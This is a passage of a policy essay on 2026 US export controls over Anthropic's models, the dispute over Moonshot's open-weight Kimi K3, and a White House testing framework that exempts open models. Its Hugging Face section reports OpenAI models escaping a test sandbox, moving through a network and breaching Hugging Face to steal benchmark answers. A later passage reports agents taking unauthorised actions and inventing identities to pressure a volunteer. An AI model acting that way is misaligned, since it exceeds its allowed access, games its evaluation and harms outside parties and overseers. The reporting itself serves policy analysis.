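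Later testing strengthened Anthropic's case. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one instance Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small older model, and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but the government did not publish its own evidence at the time.

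American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, yet a new report changed the American government's mind within three days of release. Testing an open-weight model before release would leave the same uncertainty, and anything testers missed would surface after the weights were public.

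### The end of the controls

The controls quickly drew opposition. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked for the technical evidence, the criteria for lifting the controls, and whether other public models, "including open weight models", had the same ability and remained unrestricted. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The security and technology executives who objected on behalf of defenders added to the pressure.

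Anthropic negotiated with the administration daily. Its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background to reduce friction. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The letter, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes, covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic.

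Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. His statement, reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, gave as the reason a new Bureau of Industry and Security evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. It had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on procedures for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

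Some observers doubt that the new safeguards were the whole reason for the reversal. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, thinks it showed how hard it was to keep one company's models off the market while similar abilities were available elsewhere. This is plausible, especially given Anthropic's test results, but the official explanation also fits the dates. The public record does not show how much complaints from customers and Congress mattered.

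### Why access counted as an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, with which Commerce privately tells a company that a particular export needs a licence. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chip-making equipment and semiconductors to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the June letter was far broader than usual because it covered every foreign national in the world.

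It also depended on a new interpretation of what counts as an export. When an engineer in Toronto uses Fable 5 in a web browser, the model runs in a data centre and sends back an answer, but its weights stay there. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that using software remotely in this way is not an export, as long as the user receives no controlled technology or source code. Lutnick's letter treated access itself as a release of technology, so the engineer would need a licence. So would a Canadian colleague working in Boston, because a long-standing rule on "deemed exports" treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country.

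Lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown set out the weak points in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Export law defines technology as information that someone needs to develop, produce or use some item. Lutnick did not name the item.
- One of his two legal grounds was a regulation about military intelligence, which applies to particular countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had used it before to require a licence for every foreigner everywhere.
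- Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give Commerce power over remote access. That suggests its sponsors thought Commerce did not have the power already.

His other ground was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The four members of Congress asked whether he had followed the public notice and interagency process the statute sets out for identifying such technologies. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

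Legion LegalTech's suit was still pending when Lutnick withdrew the controls. A court might well have rejected his reading of the law, but the administration restricted the models for 18 days without having to win in court. If a judge had suspended the directive and the government had later won, it could still have had the models switched off again, which it could not do with published weights.

### Why published technology is outside the rules

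Lutnick's theory depended on Fable 5 being a closed model. American export regulations exclude published technology and software, meaning unclassified material that anyone can get and pass on without restriction. A book in a library, a talk at an open conference and a file on a public website all count as published. The exclusion protects ordinary scientific exchange. It also has a practical basis, because a licence controls a transfer from one party to another, and a foreign government can download a public file without asking its original owner. Reddie gives this as the reason open-weight models have escaped export restrictions so far. The Bureau of Industry and Security likewise confined the weight controls in its AI Diffusion Rule to closed models.

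In June, Anthropic needed a licence to let a Canadian use Fable 5, even though classifiers monitored conversations and Anthropic could close accounts. If a company had posted the weights of an equally capable model on a public website, with no monitoring, the exclusion would have covered every later download.

The exclusion is a regulation, so Commerce can change it, and has made exceptions for files it considers dangerous. Until 2000, publishing encryption source code online required a licence. Since 2020, the export rules have covered certain files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun. Commerce could write a similar exception for the weights of models above some level of capability. Developers would probably challenge it as a prior restraint on speech.

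An exception would still do nothing about copies already in circulation. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish, but argues that export controls can still work, though "only at the right chokepoints". In June the chokepoint was Anthropic, which ran the models on its own servers and could be reached by letter. The nearest equivalent for an open-weight model is its developer before publication, while it still holds all the copies. Even then, a letter from the US government would have little force if the developer were in China.

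### How much the episode supports the reversal argument

*The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (Kerry, 2026), by a former acting commerce secretary, describes how the administration went within a few weeks from opposing any regulation of AI, to a voluntary review, to effectively shutting down the most advanced models. Vance's speech and the June order's clause about licensing did not prevent this, and neither did the Action Plan's aim of spreading American AI systems around the world, which the directive plainly contradicted. This is evidence against rhetorical entrapment, at least inside an administration that can describe a change of course as serving the same goal, as a Commerce spokesman did on 26 June when he said that the department had worked to ensure America "remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security".

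The speed is more impressive because officials were responding to the demonstration of a weakness, not to a disaster like the Fukushima accident that prompted Germany to act in 2011. Governments can evidently act on an early warning, even a disputed one, when they only need to send one letter.

Anthropic may have been an easy target because the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after contract talks broke down over the limits Anthropic wanted on military uses of its models. Some people therefore suspected that the administration had singled it out. But OpenAI, which had no such dispute, also limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners on 26 June at the government's request. The government's pressure was not confined to Anthropic, though only Anthropic faced a legal order.

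The controls ended quickly, which counts against reading the episode as a lasting reversal. The public had Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it, and Anthropic's remaining obligations rested on promises it had made to Lutnick. Still, the administration did not return to its position of January 2025. It kept the threat of new controls, and it had shown every developer what could happen to a company that refused to cooperate. As the defence think tank RUSI argued in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the government can also require what companies offer voluntarily. The episode resembles Higgs's account of crises, in which government power shrinks afterwards but not to its old size.

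The most important difference from open weights is that Anthropic could switch the models off. No copies had left its control, so a restriction could still work after release. The settlement also depended on this control, since Anthropic added a classifier on its own servers for all users at once and promised to watch for malicious activity. A developer that had published its weights could have done neither. The government would have had to stop the release beforehand or accept it, because it could not have suspended the model for a fortnight while engineers worked on a fix.

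Mistakes in controlling a closed model also do less damage. If Lutnick overreacted, customers lost less than three weeks of access to two models. Officials who wrongly block an open-weight release can allow it later, but they cannot undo a release they wrongly allowed, so the case for acting before the evidence is complete is stronger for open models than it was for Fable 5. The political case may be weaker, because before release officials have nothing to show the public and no user has found a jailbreak.

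The directive may have helped open models. European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch", and Kerry counts 46 countries that were already publicly funding about 135 AI projects of their own. RUSI expects some governments to rely more on open-weight models, which nobody can switch off. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen was the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and Singapore was building its national programme on it.

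## The July 2026 dispute over Chinese open models

Sixteen days after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. By several measures K3 was nearly as good as the closed models that had worried US officials in June, and the US government could not order Moonshot to switch it off. Officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with the makers of such models. American technology companies campaigned against these ideas, and the administration backed off. Lock-in from the 2025 endorsement would explain this outcome, but there are several other explanations, and most have better evidence.

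### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, probably more than any earlier open-weight model, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026). At two bytes each, the parameters would fill about 5.6 terabytes. One large hard drive can hold that, so copies are easy to keep. Running the model is much harder because it takes many expensive chips, so most people who want to use it will rent access to it from a company that has them.

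*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that independent testers ranked K3 third on one general index, second on another, and first for writing the visible parts of websites. Moonshot conceded that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models". American companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, cited an unnamed report's estimate that nearly 80% of American startups build applications on Chinese models in his letter of 29 July, *Cotton to Lutnick* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026).

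Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, under a licence that lets anyone download and modify them (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Officials therefore had eleven days' notice. On 23 July, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test that found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than other leading models (Axios, 2026, *White House draws new AI line on China*). Publication was quick by past standards. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results were held up for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated.

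Even if the testers had found K3 dangerous, the American government would have had no legal power to stop Moonshot, a company in Beijing, from publishing it. It could only make threats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made one on 22 July, and Moonshot published the weights five days later, as planned.

### The measures that officials weighed

Bessent's threat was about theft. On the same day, Michael Kratsios, who signed the Action Plan, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Kratsios defended ordinary distillation, which he said "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem", but objected to large-scale, covert distillation. Bessent wrote that in such cases "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Axios wrote that this distinction could let the administration act against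 Chinese companies without broadly restricting open models.

Even if the accusation is true, it may explain only part of K3's quality. Uren quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who had moved to OpenAI, as doubting that distillation could explain the model's performance. Fable 5 had also been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot announced K3. Stan reported in *White House* (2026) that a White House official also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed. The Bureau of Industry and Security opened a formal investigation into whether Chinese firms were getting such chips, according to Leo Schwartz of The Information.

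The New York Times later reported what officials had discussed in private, and The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises the report. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent weeks debating the options with Bessent and Lutnick. They included the following:

- **Sanctions.** The Treasury can forbid Americans to do business with a foreign company.
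- **A trade blacklist.** The usual one is Commerce's Entity List. Americans need a licence to send listed companies goods or technology. The list does not directly forbid anyone to download a free file, but most American firms would probably avoid a listed company's models.
- **A ban on American cloud companies doing business with the makers.** For a model as large as K3, this could have affected more users than the other two, since few customers can run it themselves.
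- **Limits on federal agencies.** Officials also discussed which models the government itself should be allowed to use.

All of these would have restricted American users and suppliers, but none would have removed K3 from a foreign server or stopped a criminal from renting computers abroad to run it. They would have addressed officials' concerns about American dependence on Chinese technology, or about American companies losing sales, much better than concerns about hackers.

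Officials disagreed about which of these problems mattered most. "It's not an argument with two sides, it's an argument with ten sides," a senior White House official told WIRED. Bessent was perhaps the most aggressive, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was also a hardliner. Lutnick, who had imposed the June controls on Anthropic, was more relaxed about the Chinese models. He publicly played down K3 and looked for ways to encourage American labs to release their own open models.

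### The drafts that officials stopped in 2025

Parts of the administration had tried to restrict Chinese open models before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* lists four proposals from 2025, all from unnamed sources:

1. Commerce considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List.
2. The National Security Agency and the national cyber director's office considered a public advisory about the threat from Chinese laboratories, which would have discouraged American companies from using their models.
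3. The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
4. Commerce circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation killed all four. Axios names Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who later left, as one of the leading voices among them. David Sacks, who had signed the Action Plan as the president's AI adviser, gave up his formal post in March 2026. WIRED reports that he still had direct access to Trump and helped weaken the June executive order at the last minute.

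Commerce circulated its draft rules in the summer of 2025, the same summer the White House published its endorsement. At least some officials evidently saw no contradiction between praising open models and restricting Chinese ones.

The drafts failed when a few officials with strong views were in a position to stop them. Nobody has reported that companies fought the drafts, or that a lobby created by the endorsement did. Once some of those officials had left, the proposals came back within about a year. The Algorithm, a newsletter from MIT Technology Review, judged in July 2026 that the administration had largely moved from Sacks's preference for more open AI to a belief in more government intervention. If the endorsement had locked in the government as an institution, a change of staff should have made less difference.

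### The letter of 24 July

By the time the ban returned to discussion, open models had many more organised defenders. A group of startups had already asked the White House not to restrict Chinese models (Semafor, *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI*, 2026). On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published the open letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which Microsoft had shepherded (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026).

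The NVIDIA letter begins with the open-source software of the 1980s, which now runs most of the internet. It then argues that open weights spread AI through the economy, because an organisation can use a cheap specialised model for routine work and pay for the best closed model only when it needs one. It also argues that open weights create competition among model developers, cloud companies and chip makers, and let customers keep control of their data and the improvements they make. These economic arguments are strong, and the letter's main critic later accepted most of them.

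The security argument is weaker. The signatories compare open models to open-source software, in which outsiders find flaws by reading the code. Outsiders can usefully test a published model's behaviour and study its internal workings, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers the way a programmer reads source code. The signatories also point out, correctly, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Neither point shows that publishing a dangerous model is safe.

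They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. From this they conclude that the government should not prohibit open weights, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. They ask the government to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms" and to avoid "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas.

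The signatories do not say when a restriction would stop being premature. Like the White House in its 2025 plan, they name no capability threshold. Waiting for demonstrated harm would mean acting as late as the emergency rule in the worked example.

None of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI, which do, signed within days. Willison counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and the copy of the NVIDIA letter on Microsoft's website reported more than 270 a day later. Many of the later signatories, such as Comcast, DoorDash and Spotify, are mainly users of AI. Signing required little of them, so the count is better evidence of how widely companies liked the position than of how hard they would have fought for it.

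Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, which asked regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The Decoder reports that the alliance grew from a handful of members to more than 230. Such an alliance can outlast the dispute, and its members will be ready to resist the next proposed restriction sooner.

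### Sacks's charge and Amodei's reply

The campaign's accusation came from Sacks, who wrote on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories, "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue", wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Axios's source close to the administration partly supported this, saying that closed laboratories or their allies approached officials every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

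OpenAI's position was unclear. Semafor reported that one of its executives had warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open models. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", and the company then signed the letter. OpenAI told the New York Times that progress in Chinese models was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness.

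Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the accusations in an Anthropic post on 27 July, writing that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping attackers, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

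Amodei's larger worry was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be a secret one. He therefore wanted to keep advanced chips out of China and stop industrial-scale distillation. To deal with hacking, biological weapons and models that escape human control, he asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, with exemptions for weaker models from startups and universities.

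He disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite was at least as likely. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted testers to settle the question for each model.

Sacks's charge and Amodei's denial conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different restrictions. Amodei clearly opposed a ban in his published position, but he supported action against distillation, which would mostly affect Chinese companies that publish their weights. He also supported compulsory testing, which is itself a restriction in the sense used here. The same test would also affect open and closed models differently. After a bad result, the developer of a closed model can add safeguards on its servers, as Anthropic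 did in June, but the developer of an open one might have to withhold the weights. Withholding them would be right if the model were dangerous, and it would also help Anthropic's business.

The practical weakness of Amodei's proposal is that Moonshot is outside American jurisdiction. He accepted that testing would work only if it were global and included China. He thought limited cooperation against biological weapons was possible because China shares an interest in preventing them.

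### How both sides used the Hugging Face breach

On the day Moonshot announced K3, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign that the intruder had tampered with the public models on its site.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed American models. Their safeguards blocked much of the work because they did not distinguish studying an attack from launching one. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. They worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no sensitive data left the company. The use of a Chinese model got even more attention than the intrusion, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to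 Chinese open source AI* (2026).

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) admitted that several of its closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, were responsible for the breach of Hugging Face. It had been measuring how well the models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced and its monitoring classifiers off. The test environment allowed them to reach only an internal server for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then used stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws to run code on Hugging Face's servers and take the answers from its database.

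Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said this proved that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Other supporters of open models stressed the defenders' experience, which Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) still cited in August to argue that safeguards on closed models can create security problems.

Uren expected open models to be capable of a similar attack soon, since Britain's AI Security Institute had found the leading ones only four to seven months behind the frontier. OpenAI had switched off its safeguards for the test, and anyone can quickly strip safeguards from an open model. Uren thought OpenAI had accidentally shown what misuse of future open models would look like. He still opposed an outright ban because open models were filling a gap that American laboratories had left.

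The critics' lesson seems to me more important for policy, though it depends on a forecast. The defenders' problem has a partial remedy, since OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for vetted security teams. A vetted team must still send its data to another company, and a small firm under attack may not have time to apply. But OpenAI could find the attack in its own records, then deactivate and encrypt the unreleased model, which nobody could do with a published one.

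The breach was a sudden and alarming focusing event, but it did little to help people who wanted restrictions on open models. The public first heard of it as a story about a Chinese open model helping the victim, and then as one about a closed American laboratory losing control of its own models. A similar intrusion by a modified open model might have strengthened the case for restrictions, provided that investigators could identify the model.

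### Why the administration backed off

After the industry outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times report. In August it left open models out of its voluntary testing framework, though Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the administration's approach to Chinese models remained unsettled. Officials had wanted to restrict a kind of technology that the White House had endorsed, and resistance from people who depended on it helped stop them, so in that respect the outcome matched the lock-in argument's prediction.

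The endorsement's role in the dispute is hard to find. The letter appeared a year and a day after the Action Plan, and its signatories were trying to persuade the same administration. They asked for some of the same things as the plan, including more computing power for startups and researchers, but never mentioned it. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* also argued against restrictions on economic and security grounds, and mentioned the plan only to cite the organization's own submission to the White House. Rhetorical entrapment requires someone to quote the old promises, as the countries applying to join the European Union did. In July 2026, the most prominent opponents of a ban did not do so in public.

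The companies may have had a good reason not to quote the plan. The administration had endorsed American open models, and Moonshot's was Chinese, so officials could have replied that they were protecting the plan. Supporting American open models is easy to reconcile with restricting Chinese ones. Cotton's letter asked Lutnick to do both, by barring government contractors from using Chinese models and nurturing an American open ecosystem. The July dispute therefore tested the endorsement on models that its wording barely protected.

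The signatories' commercial motives explain their position better than official endorsement does. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it gains when there are more models. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. Replit builds products on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, that it wanted the "price pressure" Chinese models create. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power. These companies would have had the same interests if the White House had never praised open models.

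There were at least two other reasons for restraint. President Xi Jinping was due to visit Washington in September, and industry officials did not expect hard measures before then. The administration had earlier held back from adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, against an interagency group's recommendation, to avoid inflaming relations with Beijing, according to TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*. The joint test of K3 had also weakened the security case for restrictions. Lutnick and Sacks both cited the evidence that American models were still ahead to argue against alarm.

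The retreat was also incomplete. The Defense Department already barred its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, and the chip investigation was still open. One of Axios's sources described a "slower and more durable" process of procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models. Companies defeated the sudden, visible measures, but they have a harder time organising against many separate purchasing decisions.

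### Evidence that would separate endorsement from commercial interest

The best evidence would be government memos and emails from 2025, along with later interviews with the officials who stopped the four drafts. If those officials told their colleagues that a restriction would contradict the Action Plan, then the endorsement helped stop the drafts, even though no company quoted it in public. If they argued only from innovation and competition, the plan was probably another result of their views and not a cause of the outcome. The dates would also help, because the plan cannot have stopped a draft that was abandoned before July 2025.

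Researchers could use investment records to test whether the endorsement created new defenders of open models. They could also compare how fast companies adopted open models before and after July 2025, and whether adoption grew faster in the United States than in countries whose governments had said nothing. American developers of open models, such as Reflection AI, which signed the letter and pitched its own policy framework to the administration, are especially relevant. If their investors cited the White House's support as a reason to put money in, that would be policy feedback. A startup's decision to use Qwen or Kimi because it was cheap would not show that the endorsement had an effect.

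Companies that signed against their commercial interests would also help show whether the endorsement had an effect. OpenAI and Google both signed despite earning most of their AI revenue from closed models, but either could have done so out of ordinary self-interest. Google also publishes open models and sells access to other companies' models, and OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's products off the market. Companies had also protested against the June controls on closed models, which the endorsement did not cover, so they evidently don't need an endorsement to put pressure on Washington.

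A dangerous American open model would provide the most direct test. If it had similar abilities to a Chinese open model and a similar number of American business users, commercial interest alone would produce about equal resistance to restricting either one. If officials hesitated much longer over the American model and cited the White House's promises as the reason, the endorsement would be part of the explanation. Favouring the American model would not be enough evidence on its own, because a government that wanted to protect its own industry would do the same.

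## The August 2026 exemption for open models

On 4 August 2026, eight days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, White House officials showed the leading American AI companies the testing framework that Trump had ordered in June. The framework exempted open-weight models. The July dispute was about Chinese models, which the 2025 endorsement barely protected. The August exemption also covered American open models, so it is a better test of whether the endorsement makes restriction harder. Within days, however, reports suggested that the exemption might be temporary.

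### What officials showed the companies

The White House did not publish the framework, so public knowledge of it comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Officials also wrote that nothing in the framework should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. Three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption to Politico (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

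Ramkumar (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that closed models count as state of the art based on their performance on cybersecurity and hacking benchmarks. These tests would presumably miss a model, open or closed, that was ordinary at hacking but unusually helpful for making a biological weapon. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and thought Meta and SpaceX might not have to submit anything.

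The June order set up a review of up to 30 days. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and even the developer's employees have limited access. Officials from several parts of the administration share the review, and they asked for models as close to release as possible.

Nobody outside the government can say exactly where the threshold lies. According to a person familiar with the briefing, officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Of the three conditions, a developer can check for itself only whether its model is closed.

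The tests are voluntary, but executives told Ramkumar that skipping them would be risky if someone raised safety concerns afterwards. Anthropic's experience in June gave them good reason to think so. OpenAI had delayed its latest models while officials finished the framework. The exemption therefore spared open developers the tests and some informal pressure.

Chinese open models were also exempt, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* (Fung, 2026). Including them would have achieved little, since the framework relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with Washington. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios. He saw the use of Chinese models as a separate fight over access and government purchasing.

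### Why officials may have left open models out

The White House did not explain the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* offered two possible reasons. One is that a safety review of an open model would be ineffective, because anyone can remove the safeguards after downloading it. This is not a good reason to skip the review, because testers can remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model would do for an attacker. The results also matter more for an open model, because its release cannot be undone.

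Tech Brew thought the more likely reason was that the administration wanted American companies to build more open models to compete with Chinese ones. This fits what officials were saying in public. On the same day as the White House meetings, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, appeared at a security conference in Las Vegas with the chief executive of Reflection AI, an American developer of open models. Cairncross said the administration wanted to build American open source and "make it the preferential adoption by planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). A few weeks earlier, he had taken a hard line on Chinese open models.

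Nvidia, which sells chips and publishes open models, also had unusually good access to the people making the decision. Its staff took part in the meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been in Washington the week before to see Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, so he had a chance to argue for the exemption. Nobody has reported what he asked for, or whether officials had already made up their minds.

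Incidents that summer probably mattered too. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed, also on 4 August, that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. Together with OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July, this gave officials reason to look first at the most capable closed models, and no open model had caused a comparable scandal.

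The exemption also did not clearly benefit every open-model developer. Some told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, and some feared that customers would prefer closed models that had a kind of government approval. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* made a similar point about banks, which like to run models on their own machines but are accountable for the risks. A government test would give banks something to show their auditors. Open developers might therefore resist a voluntary test much less than they resisted the measures against Chinese models in July.

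### Reports that the exemption was provisional

*SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), an article on the conservative news site the Daily Signal, reported that officials had told the companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open models. Industry sources also told Mitchell that the framework would change as the technology developed. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese report from the same day that drew on American coverage, likewise said that exempt models might face review after a breakthrough in capability.

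On 12 August, WIRED reported that the White House was preparing to add open models once they reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. PYMNTS described this as reversing, or at least softening, the position officials had given companies earlier in the month.

Because the threshold names particular models, Mythos and GPT-5.6, it stays fixed, and open models will reach it sooner or later. If it were based on the state of the art, meaning the best models of the day, it would rise whenever someone released a stronger closed model. Open models trail closed ones by some months, so they could keep improving for years without ever reaching that threshold, even after they had become dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which makes the difference between the two definitions larger.

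Even the stricter version would only trigger a voluntary test, so the developer of an open model could get a bad result and publish the model anyway. Officials would have at most 30 days to persuade the developer not to, or to find another legal power to stop it. They would learn about the danger while a restriction could still work, but they would have to decide then how to respond, whereas NTIA had wanted the government to decide in advance.

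By early December there was no public sign that officials had made the change, but they could have done so without telling anyone except the companies involved. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the text. Neil Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, accepted that the government might need to classify its hacking benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". The secrecy is a particular problem for open developers, who need to know before they publish whether a model is near the threshold.

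### A ceiling pegged to Chinese models

A few weeks before the exemption, Washington had discussed a much tougher idea. On 13 July, The Washington Post reported a proposal to bar American companies from releasing open models better than the best Chinese open models. The next day, a senior White House official signalled that the administration might still take executive action over open models and China, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026).

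The ceiling would rise each time a Chinese laboratory published a stronger model, so the limit on American companies would depend on what laboratories in Beijing and Hangzhou chose to publish. The ceiling would never fall, because nobody can withdraw published weights. If it had been in force in July, Moonshot would have raised it on the 27th by publishing K3.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a single score measures ability and that models become dangerous at 100. Two American companies want to publish models, one scoring 90 and the other 104.

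| Rule | American model scoring 90 | American model scoring 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity ceiling, best Chinese open model at 80 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Parity ceiling, best Chinese open model at 92 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Parity ceiling, best Chinese open model at 105 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Danger threshold at 100 | Allowed | Blocked |

The parity ceiling blocks a harmless model in the first row and allows a dangerous one in the third. In both cases, only the Chinese rivals have changed, not the American models. A company could not make its model publishable under this rule by making it safer.

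The argument for the proposal is reasonable and close to NTIA's idea of marginal risk. If a Chinese model scoring 105 is already free to download, an American one scoring 104 may add little danger, and blocking it would mainly hurt the American company. The ceiling would also stop American developers from giving adversaries new abilities, which is the free-riding the Action Plan had criticized.

The strength of the argument depends on how the models are compared. K3 did much better on general indexes than at hacking, so a ceiling based on general scores would have let an American company publish a model that matched K3 overall but was much better at hacking. Size also matters, because an American model with K3's score that ran on one machine would be available to far more attackers.

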